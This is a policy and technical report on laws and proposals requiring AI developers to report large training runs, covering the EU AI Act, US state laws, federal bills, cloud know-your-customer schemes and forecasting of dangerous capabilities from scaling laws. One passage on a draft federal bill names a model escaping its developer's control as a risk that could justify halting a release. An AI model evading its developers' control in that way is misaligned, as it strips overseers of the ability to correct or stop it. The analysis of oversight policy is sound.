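If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can fine it and classify the model without a notification. But it first has to learn of the model, and the act, unlike the cloud proposal, doesn't make cloud providers report their customers' training runs. The AI Office has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints from companies that build on a developer's model. An employee could report an undeclared training run through the whistleblower channel, but the complaints will mostly be about models already in use.

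The office began using its powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. His firm represents developers under the act, so he is well placed to know. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which according to Huxiu is the day a Commission vice-president publicly confirmed them.

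Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other concerned safety, security, outside evaluations, and how developers monitor their models after release. The Swiss news report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies the Commission had asked for information. According to Mätzler, the requests show that the office expects developers to have checked by now whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Developers of models that meet them also had to answer questions about their additional duties.

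The unit that supervises the most advanced models has only 37 officials, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news report based on Politico's reporting. They oversee American companies such as OpenAI and Google and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. Since a notice contains little more than a number and a method, its value depends on whether the unit has time to follow up before training ends.

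### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Huxiu notes that later retraining counts towards the total. Most of the Act's reporting duties fall on companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

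A company can therefore come under SB 53 by starting a training run, but the law doesn't require it to tell anyone that it has started. It requires large developers to:

- publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks;
- publish a report on each new model by the time they release it;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days;
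- send that office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

The summaries of internal use come closest to early warning, because officials could learn from them that a developer has an unreleased model with worrying abilities. But there is nothing to assess until the model is in use inside the company, so a summary would usually arrive after most of the training.

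SB 53 has a different aim from the 2024 proposals. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. The law lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives the government ways to check their claims. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. *Trust but Verify* also says the state will need to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

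New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register through a state portal by that date. They will have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A new state body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will oversee them.

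Registration will give New York a list of the large developers, but nothing in The Paypers' account suggests that they have to update it when they start training a new model. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with a European fine for a company of that size. The state may take action against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to say how.

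Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, with duties similar to California's. It adds annual independent audits of developers' compliance starting in 2028, according to a November 2026 overview by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Huxiu points out that developing a model, not only releasing it, can bring a company under the Illinois law, but says the core disclosure duties in the state laws start with deployment. An auditor might come across a training run while examining a developer's safety procedures, but annual audits are too infrequent to give warning of a three-month run.

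SB 53 doesn't require developers to give notice of a training run. The New York and Illinois laws don't appear to either, since neither The Paypers nor Tam mentions such a duty. The revenue limits also leave out smaller companies. A developer like Jacaranda could spend €144 million on a single training run and still have far less than $500 million in revenue, so New York's duties and most of California's would not apply to it.

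### Federal demands and bills

At the federal level, developers have few binding duties to report. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers renting advanced chips to companies from China and other listed countries. Tam writes that, for developers in general, the administration has mostly relied on companies to act voluntarily. He cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and a framework under which the government carries out cybersecurity evaluations.

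In October 2026 the White House demanded that AI companies disclose incidents, but it is unclear what penalty a company would face for refusing. Companies can only disclose incidents that have already happened, so if officials learn from a disclosure that a model can attack other computers, they learn it after the model has done so.

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed bills that would require incident reports, independent audits and pre-release tests. None had become law when Tam wrote his overview in late November.

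The AI company Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The framework behind the draft applies only to developers of very large models, and only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would include a well-funded company with little revenue so far, which New York's revenue test leaves out.

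Under the draft, developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer. An evaluator that found an "imminent" risk of a kind named in the bill would have to inform the department within 72 hours. An evaluator that visits during a training run could alert officials before the model is finished, although Baker Botts mentions no duty to announce the run.

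The department could also ask a federal judge to halt a model's release or use. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reports, disclosure of risks and outside evaluation. Anthropic would have to follow these rules, and it has an interest in being regulated under one federal system instead of several state ones.

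Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed something closer to a report on training. Its plan would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, to give Washington a closer view of AI's part in that work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Ziosi and her co-authors explain that governments might want this information because AI's abilities could improve extremely fast if AI came to do all the research that goes into better AI. It could be useful for officials to learn how a company develops its models, but the disclosure would be a poor guide to whether the next model will be good at hacking.

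The table compares the main duties with Anthropic's draft.

| Law or bill | What triggers a report | When it is due | Who receives it | What it contains | Notice of a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model will pass 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of knowing, often before training | AI Office | Compute estimate and method | Yes, if the model is for the EU market |
| California, SB 53 | Release, incident or assessment of internal use | By release; within 15 days; usually every three months | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Model report; incident details; risk summary | No |
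| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Being a large developer; release; incident | Registration by 1 January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | DIGIT; public | Registration; framework and model reports; incident details | Apparently not |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Similar to California, plus audits | Audits every year from 2028 | State; public | Similar to California, plus audit findings | Apparently not |
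| Anthropic's draft bill | New model, incident or imminent risk | Imminent risks within 72 hours | Department of Commerce; public | Safety plans, model reports, incident details | None in Baker Botts' summary |

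## The main views on reporting training runs

Few laws make developers announce a training run, and people disagree about whether more should. Researchers, think tanks and trade associations made most of the arguments between 2023 and 2025, many of them in comments on the two American proposals. Most accepted that the government had good reason to learn more about powerful AI models or foreign hackers. They disagreed about who should report, what should trigger a report, and whether officials would learn enough to justify the burden.

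### Report large runs early, through cloud providers

Shortly before Biden signed his order on AI, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud providers check their largest customers much as banks check theirs. Egan and Heim were responding to a gap in American export controls, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China but still let Chinese companies rent the same chips over the internet. They thought a general ban on such rentals would cost American providers business and encourage China to find other supplies. They wanted the government to monitor large rentals instead, and to require a licence only for companies on its export blacklist.

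Their main argument was that the government can control rented computing power more precisely than exported chips. It can't recall a chip that has left the country, but a provider can cut off a rental at any time. The provider's billing records also let it spot a very large customer without looking at anyone's code or data.

The checks would apply above a compute threshold, initially about the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4, one of the leading models of 2023. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so they expected few customers to reach the threshold. The provider would find out who owned and ran the customer's company and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without passing the checks.

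Providers would report only customers that fit a "high-risk" profile, such as a company that has unexplained funding, has strong ties to a country of concern, or requests far more compute than the best existing models needed. The 2024 cloud proposal was broader because its identity checks covered even the smallest foreign customers and its training reports did not depend on whether a customer seemed suspicious.

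Egan and Heim expected the burden to be low because most customers would use either far less compute than the threshold or far more, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars already involves negotiations with a sales team. They also drew warnings from banking, where American institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on complying with rules against financial crime in 2022. Regulators did not enforce the main reporting law for its first decade or so, and many banks ignored it until the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Bank customers learned to split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 limit for reports. Egan and Heim expected some AI developers to split training runs in the same way, and wanted providers to compare their customer lists, although competition law might make this difficult.

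They acknowledged that the scheme would miss small, specialised models, including some that could help with cyber attacks. The government would learn from the scheme who was working at the cutting edge of AI, and officials would then have to find out whether the work was dangerous.

In 2024 Egan and Heim went further in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which they wrote with several other researchers. The group wanted providers to check American developers as well as foreign ones, because dangerous models could also come from American companies. The government could then use providers' records to check what developers reported about their own runs. With new legal powers, providers could also stop runs that broke the rules. To protect customers' privacy, a provider might report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The group did not adopt the plan to identify every foreign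 customer, noting that critics considered it ineffective and harmful to privacy.

These checks are weakest where the developer and the provider are the same company, as at Google, or close partners, as OpenAI and Microsoft were when the group wrote. Both sides gain from rapid progress, so both have a reason to file false reports. This weakness is serious because such companies carry out much of the most advanced training. The group suggested outside inspections, whistleblower protections, and rules to keep providers independent of their customers.

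The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also worried about enforcement in its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024). It thought the proposed rules would help somewhat, but pointed out that BIS would mostly be reading providers' written procedures and would have little way to know whether anyone followed them. It wanted each provider to submit a small random sample of cases every year, showing how the provider had treated actual customers. It also suggested reports on foreign customers whose use of the cloud could make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The group believed that IEEPA already allowed this because an earlier president had declared an emergency over such weapons.

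Caputo (2025) explained the case for early reports and questioned whether it still held. Regulators can see which companies are scaling up pre-training by tracking the chips and other resources they use. Scaling laws, the statistical relationships between compute and performance, roughly predict how capable a model will be, so governments have time to prepare. But Caputo saw growing evidence that progress through ever larger pre-training runs was ending. If so, officials could know about every large pre-training run and still be surprised by what a model can do. Egan and Heim had planned for the government to adjust the threshold over time, but that helps only if some amount of compute still separates the worrying models from the rest.

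### Identify customers first and wait for allies

Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) commented on the cloud proposal, advising BIS to go ahead with the identity checks and postpone the AI reports.

Feldgoise and Dohmen first argued that BIS had explained why it wanted to identify customers, but not why the government should monitor the training of models rather than their use. The harm a model does depends largely on how it is used, and an attacker doesn't need to train one. Criminals had already used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, in cyber attacks. Someone who downloads a finished model and runs it on a rented server has no training run to report. Feldgoise and Dohmen suggested that BIS might target attacks more precisely by looking for dangerous models in use on cloud servers, if that was technically feasible.

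They also found the definition of a cyber-relevant model too broad. They thought any model that can write code has "potential capabilities" for cyber attacks, and most of the latest language models can write code. They considered a compute threshold an imperfect way to decide which models were "large" enough to report, but probably the best option. If BIS set the threshold too low, officials would receive more reports than they could review, but too high a threshold would miss smaller models with dangerous abilities.

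Even with a well-chosen threshold, reports could come before a model's worrying abilities are known. A developer may train a model in several rounds, each using more compute than the threshold, and the model might show no worrying abilities after the first round but have them by the last. Developers often understand such abilities only after extensive red-team tests, or after the released model has caused harm. An accurate report on the first round could therefore give officials no reason to act.

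Their last argument was that developers could avoid being reported by renting from foreign providers, because BIS had power only over American ones. Criminals would have a clear reason to switch, but legitimate companies might also do so to protect their trade secrets. American providers would then lose business, and the government would no longer see the training it wanted to monitor. Allied governments might also resent American companies reporting on their developers to Washington. Feldgoise and Dohmen therefore wanted BIS to persuade allies to adopt matching rules first.

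CSET's earlier *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* argued similarly that restricting Chinese customers' access to chips through the cloud would have limited benefits, outweighed by drawbacks that included less visibility into China's AI work.

Feldgoise and Dohmen admitted that attackers could move abroad to avoid identity checks too, but still supported the checks as a first step that might deter some attackers and help identify others. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade group whose members include cloud providers, was much more sceptical. It argued that a determined attacker would use a false identity or an intermediary, and cited a presidential advisory committee that had found it unclear, at best, whether the checks would be useful. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024)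 criticised the checks as a threat to consumers and free speech online.

Supporters of early reports also want allies to take part, but would not wait for them to join. Egan and Heim argued that even a purely domestic scheme would matter worldwide because American companies had such a large share of the cloud market. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, they and their co-authors proposed that a provider could report to the customer's own government, which would share some information with the United States. They also considered selling the best chips only to countries that joined the scheme, but warned that this could hurt the American chip industry. Waiting also has a drawback, since allies can't match a rule that no country has written yet.

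### Judge models by their performance

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology policy think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), responded to the developer proposal in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*. It supported collecting information about the AI industry, which it thought would help the government better understand the country's strengths and vulnerabilities. But it objected to using compute as the trigger for reporting, because some models that take a great deal of compute pose little threat and some that take less are more capable and more dangerous.

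Under the developer proposal, a company that used 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model that generates film scenes would have had to report, but one that used 4 × 10^25 to train a model that is excellent at finding software vulnerabilities would not. The Center for Data Innovation wanted thresholds based on performance instead, and wanted officials to revise them as AI improved. It pointed out that the government's AI Safety Institute, in the same department as BIS, had published draft guidelines for assessing risk by a model's capabilities. The Center conceded that the link between capability and harm can be unclear, but considered capability a far better starting point than compute.

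The Center also worried that informal contributors to open-source projects in several countries might not be able to tell BIS who owns a model they built together. In 2024 this was not yet a pressing problem for training, because 10^26 operations cost far more than such a group could normally pay. The problem would matter more if BIS lowered the threshold.

The main difficulty with performance thresholds is that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Center named no test or score and did not explain how a company would apply one to a run it was still planning. Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose own proposal concerns companies rather than models, also pointed out that if discovering a dangerous ability triggered new legal duties, developers would have a reason not to look for one.

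The European rules partly combine the two approaches, since a developer can use test results or forecasts to contest a classification based on compute. Performance can therefore affect which models stay under supervision, but it can give early warning only if the forecasts are accurate.

### Narrow the duty

Trade associations wrote many of the comments on the cloud proposal. Some commenters wanted the Commerce Department to drop the disclosure duties entirely, while others wanted it to narrow them, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*.

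Their most practical objection was that cloud providers don't have the information BIS wanted. According to SIIA, a provider normally sees how much computing power a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure, but not what the model can do or how the customer trains and protects it. Several associations made the same point in a joint letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), and called the structure of the rule "not practically implementable". Providers could ask their customers, but the US-China Business Council, or USCBC (2024), expected customers to refuse because they regard the information as confidential and proprietary.

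SIIA also objected to the words "could result", because they would lead a cautious provider to demand information from nearly every foreign customer. SIIA predicted that BIS would then have to search for a few dangerous customers among many irrelevant reports. It wanted the duty to cover only use that "results in" the training of a large model, and asked BIS to define such models by technical criteria that providers can see.

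It also wanted to exclude fine-tuning. That would spare many small customers, but it could hide the stage at which a model learns to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA 2024) agreed that any workable criteria would have to depend on the amount and type of computing power, because providers see nothing else. But it called compute a poor measure of risk and only a rough one of a model's size and abilities, and noted that nobody had yet developed a better measure. CTA and SIIA were therefore close to Egan and Heim on what should trigger a report, though they disagreed with them about whether reporting was worthwhile.

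The associations also saw a conflict with the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law that generally forbids cloud providers to disclose customer records to the government without legal process, such as a subpoena. The training reports would have included customers' names, addresses and means of payment, which SIIA and CTA considered such records. SIIA argued that an agency can't override a statute with a regulation. But BIS was also acting under a statute, IEEPA, so a court might have had to decide how to reconcile the two laws. BIS never finished the rule, which left the question open. Congress could settle it by adding an explicit exception to the privacy law.

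CTA also worried that foreign governments could cite the American rule to demand the same confidential information from American companies abroad, and that hackers would have a new target. SIIA feared that the rule would weaken European confidence in American privacy protections and endanger the agreement on transferring personal data from the EU to the United States.

SIIA's estimate of the cost needs some caution. American banks spent about $25 billion on customer checks in 2019, or 5.2% of their revenue. SIIA applied the same percentage to the $48.6 billion revenue of the American cloud industry:

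0.052 × $48.6 billion ≈ $2.5 billion a year

This figure is about 15 times the highest in the BIS estimate, but it covers the identity checks, not the training reports. It also assumes that cloud providers would spend as large a share of their revenue as banks do, although SIIA warned elsewhere in the same comment against easy comparisons between the two industries.

Smaller providers had more reason to worry about cost. Most members of the i2Coalition, which wrote *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), are small or medium-sized businesses, such as web hosting companies. A compute threshold would spare nearly all of them from reporting training runs, as Egan and Heim intended, but the identity checks would apply to every provider.

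Many of these groups, including SIIA, CTA and the software trade association BSA, wanted to separate the cloud proposal's identity checks from its AI reports. SIIA argued that officials and industry had discussed identity checks for years, while hardly anyone had studied the AI reports. SIIA also wanted to replace the identity checks with anti-abuse programmes, which BIS had offered only as a way to earn an exemption. The Center for AI Policy proposed random case samples, which would have shown whether these programmes worked.

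The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, made a narrower complaint about the developer proposal. BIS had estimated that reporting would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. After surveying its members, the Chamber said this was too low, because each report would involve people who run the computers, build and test the models, forecast demand and give legal advice. It gave no estimate of its own. It asked BIS to require reports yearly instead of quarterly, and to explain whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already declared.

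Annual reports would save work, but a whole training run could easily start and end between two reports. A company that reported every January could decide in March to train a model from May to July, and BIS would not hear of it until more than five months after the run ended. Annual reports could give early warning only if companies also had to announce new plans during the year.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked BIS to keep the reports confidential and secure, and to exempt them from Freedom of Information Act requests. The secrecy provision in the Defense Production Act doesn't prevent theft, and a collection of reports on the country's largest clusters and training runs would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

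### Regulate the company instead of the run

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that the law apply to companies that spend heavily on advanced AI. They rejected triggers based on a property of a particular model, such as the compute used to train it or a dangerous ability.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence against compute thresholds was o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It performed much better than other leading models in mathematics and coding, and it improved further with more time, and therefore more computing power, to think about a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models in both subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered it almost certain that o1-mini had taken fewer than 10^26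 operations to train, so a threshold at that level would have missed it. Counting training operations also leaves out the computing power a model uses to think about its answers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also expected lawmakers to find it increasingly hard to define training compute. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the lost work count? If a model keeps learning after its release, is its ordinary use part of its training? If an AI system discovers a more efficient design, should a new model with that design fall under the rules because the older system did? They accepted that lawmakers could answer such questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold. The European Commission has answered only a few of these questions for its own rules.

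They thought thresholds for dangerous abilities were no better, because people disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Such abilities are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to confirm.

Their sample law would cover any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced, general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They meant the figure only as an illustration. They estimated that five to ten American firms develop the most advanced AI, and believed that legislators could keep track of these firms more easily than of their models.

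The duties would then cover the company as a whole. A rule about models would not cover a foreign power that might steal a training method to build its own model, or an employee who might sabotage a company's safety systems. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one can carry out complex tasks by itself and a weaker one knows more about making biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan compared AI developers with banks, where a failure in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrasted this with drug manufacturers, whose actions don't normally make a drug more dangerous after it has left the factory.

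This approach works best if the danger comes from the largest companies. Jacaranda, the hypothetical Brazilian developer, would be far below the $1 billion threshold. A foreign intelligence service would not declare its spending. A cloud provider might at least notice that an unfamiliar customer had ordered 20,000 chips.

Ball and Ramakrishnan did not claim that their approach should replace all others, and they left open which duties the companies should have. A law could cover companies based on their spending and require them to announce each large training run. Such a law would have the company-based trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted and still give the government early notice.

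### How positions have changed since 2024

The groups that commented on the two proposals have had little reason to revise their views, because BIS never issued a final rule. The clearest change is among the supporters of early reports. Egan and Heim relied on a compute threshold in 2023, but by March 2024 they and their co-authors wanted to supplement it. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggested that a model's training data, architecture or training method might also indicate risk. Six months later, the release of o1 gave their critics a stronger argument against relying on compute.

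Since then, lawmakers have combined tests for models with tests for companies. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared AI rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found broad agreement on safety measures but disagreement about what to govern. California's law and Anthropic's draft federal bill each use both kinds of test, and the draft's spending test of $1 billion a year is close to the example in the Carnegie paper.

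In November 2026, BIS also returned to the gap in export controls that concerned Egan and Heim, with a rule on renting out advanced chips. The rule does not create a general system for checking large customers.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published their own blueprint for federal legislation, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The group also reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of advanced models on unspecified criteria. Ball had joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the Carnegie paper, but blocking releases is different from what he and Ramakrishnan had proposed. It also happens after training, so it gives officials none of the early notice that the 2024 proposals sought.

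### Five factual questions behind the disagreement

Much of this disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

The views depend to different degrees on whether anyone can predict a model's dangerous abilities before training. Egan and Heim's argument relies only on a rough prediction, that larger runs are more likely to produce models with new abilities. The Center for Data Innovation needs a much more accurate prediction for performance to trigger reports before training. If prediction is poor, Feldgoise and Dohmen's case for delay is stronger, and so is the trade associations' complaint that providers can't judge what a customer's model will do. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal doesn't require a prediction, because it bases a company's duties on its spending.

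People also disagree about how well training compute identifies the threatening models. Egan and Heim's scheme works only if a compute threshold catches most of them without overwhelming officials with reports on harmless ones. Feldgoise and Dohmen's position requires only that compute be a better guide than the alternatives, and so does the trade associations' position, if there is to be a reporting duty at all. The Center for Data Innovation, like Ball and Ramakrishnan, chooses another trigger mainly because it considers compute a poor guide.

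The role of cloud providers depends on whether they can recognise a training run from the outside. Egan and Heim's proposal requires them to do this without reading the customer's code or data. The trade associations' strongest objection assumes that providers see little beyond the amount and type of computing power. If BIS adopted Feldgoise and Dohmen's suggestion to watch how customers use models, providers would also have to recognise a dangerous model in operation. The approaches of the Center for Data Innovation and of Ball and Ramakrishnan don't depend on what providers can recognise, because they put the duties on developers.

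The Center for Data Innovation relies most on tests, because its thresholds work only if tests reliably reveal dangerous abilities. Egan and Heim's approach doesn't require a test to raise the first alarm, but officials need one to find out whether the alarm was justified. CTA wanted agreed technical benchmarks before BIS wrote any rules, so its position depends on such benchmarks being achievable. Feldgoise and Dohmen assume in their argument about timing that tests often reveal abilities late. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect tests during training to be unreliable, but their approach still requires companies to learn something from testing that regulators can use.

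The views also depend on whether developers can train outside the rules' reach. Feldgoise and Dohmen's case for waiting and much of the trade associations' case for narrowing the duty assume that customers can easily move to foreign providers. Egan and Heim's view depends on such moves being difficult for the largest runs, at least until other countries join, and on runs being hard to split among several providers. The Center for Data Innovation's view and Ball and Ramakrishnan's both depend on the developers of the most capable models remaining under American law. Ball and Ramakrishnan's also depends on companies being unable to escape the spending test by dividing into smaller ones.

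## Can dangerous abilities be predicted before training?

Before a large training run, a developer can predict quite accurately how well the finished model will predict text, and can roughly forecast its general ability. Specific skills, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, are much harder to forecast. Recent forecasts of AI's hacking ability have tended to be too low.

### What a scaling law predicts

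When a language model predicts the next token, it gives every possible token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 8% would have a loss of about 2.5. At 15%, the loss would be about 1.9.

Loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, and researchers call the relationship a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this form:

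L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows; a sets its size, and b, which is negative, sets how quickly it shrinks. A developer finds the three constants by training several small models and fitting a curve to their losses.

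Suppose that c is 1.5 and b is −0.1, and that a small model trained with 10^22 operations has a loss of 2.5. More compute can reduce the remaining 1.0. A run of 10^26 operations uses 10,000 times as much, which multiplies that part by:

10,000^(−0.1) ≈ 0.4

The developer would therefore predict a loss of 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9.

This works only if the developer trains the large model in the same way as the small ones. A fuller formula separates the two things on which a developer can spend compute:

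L(P, D) = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

P is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that always remains, and A, B, α and β are constants. Developers often train a smaller model on more data than is optimal for their compute under this formula, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The model's loss is then higher than the same compute could have achieved. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by calculating the least compute that would have produced the same loss. An official who knows only the number of operations used in training can't make that correction.

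### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI made forecasts because it couldn't adjust a run as large as GPT-4's by trial and error. It trained smaller models with the same methods, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute for each, and fitted the scaling law to their losses on some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began, without using any results from it, and the actual loss was very close to the prediction.

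OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that solve it. Averaged over a group of problems, the pass rates roughly followed this pattern, where q and k are positive constants:

average of −log(pass rate) = qC^(−k)

The left side shrinks as models improve, from 2.3 at a pass rate of 10% to 0.7 at 50%. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its forecasts before training ended. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

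OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of all six groups. Its method needs problems that the small models solve at least once in many attempts, because a pass rate of zero gives no curve to extend. The method would fail for the same reason on a dangerous ability that small models lack entirely.

Sometimes a trend reverses. The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better, contrary to what extending the earlier trend would have predicted. OpenAI concluded that some abilities were still hard to predict. It planned to record forecasts for more abilities before future large runs and hoped other developers would do the same.

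### Why gradual improvement can look sudden

Loss is a poor guide to hacking ability because it averages over every kind of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to code that exploits a vulnerability, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1. The model has become much better at predicting such code, but its overall loss has fallen by only 0.0001.

An attack also takes many steps. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and a single failure ends the attack, its chance of completing all 32 steps is p^32.

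| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A test that counted only completed attacks would show almost no ability at a 90% success rate per step and a serious threat at 98%. A small error in predicting the per-step rate also becomes a large error in predicting whether the whole attack succeeds. If someone predicts 95% per step and is wrong by three percentage points, the model's real chance of completing the attack could be as low as 7% or as high as 52%.

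In real attacks, some steps are harder than others, and a model that notices a failure can often try again. A second independent try at each step raises the success rate per step from 90% to 99%, and the chance of completing the attack from 3% to 72%. Better tools might give the model that second try without further training.

Tools made a large difference in Pimpale and colleagues' work on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' own simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one. A developer forecasting what people will do with a model therefore has to guess what tools they will build after training.

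### The dispute over abrupt new abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and said that further scaling might produce more such abilities. Under this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from smaller models. A regulator who accepts this has a reason to watch every very large run, since nobody can know in advance which abilities will appear.

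Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that apparent jumps depend heavily on how researchers grade the results. As Pimpale and colleagues summarize it, the same progress can look abrupt under one measure and smooth under another. In the 32-step attack, for example, the rate of completed attacks rises abruptly even if success per step rises gradually. A company under attack will care most about whether the attack is completed, but a forecaster who can measure success per step in weaker models may be able to predict the jump.

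*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) gives some support to this more hopeful view. If researchers test only five models of very different sizes, a smooth but steep curve can look like a jump. Ruan and his co-authors used many more models to re-examine four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. They could often predict where performance would rise sharply, even from models that did only slightly better than guessing. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, meaning a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools.

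Pimpale and colleagues point out that forecasters can use their method for a new family of models only after testing some members of that family. This matters for reporting rules because a developer can test small trial models, but an official who has only a new company's plan can't.

Finding an ability while it is still very weak also takes many attempts. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts will see no successes 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs about 30,000 attempts. That is practical for short programming problems, but for a hacking task with AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, it could take up to 75 billion tokens.

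*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) used very fine measurements of this sort and found curves that fitted existing results on some emergent tasks, but it did not yet predict performance on those tasks. The models it tested had at most 2.4 billion parameters, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), so the findings may not apply to larger ones. The survey also describes work that found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

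Researchers could also choose tests that make forecasting easier. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) argues for designing evaluations whose results change predictably with scale. For hacking, this might mean giving credit for each completed step of an attack, although a regulator would still need to know how partial success relates to real harm.

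### How well forecasters can predict benchmark scores

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Two methods went straight from training compute or release date to the score. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, z, and then converted it to a score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(mz + n))

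The researchers fitted the constants m and n to earlier models. The curve is nearly flat for very weak and very strong models and steep in between. For z, the researchers used either an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, or a single number calculated from a model's scores on several benchmarks.

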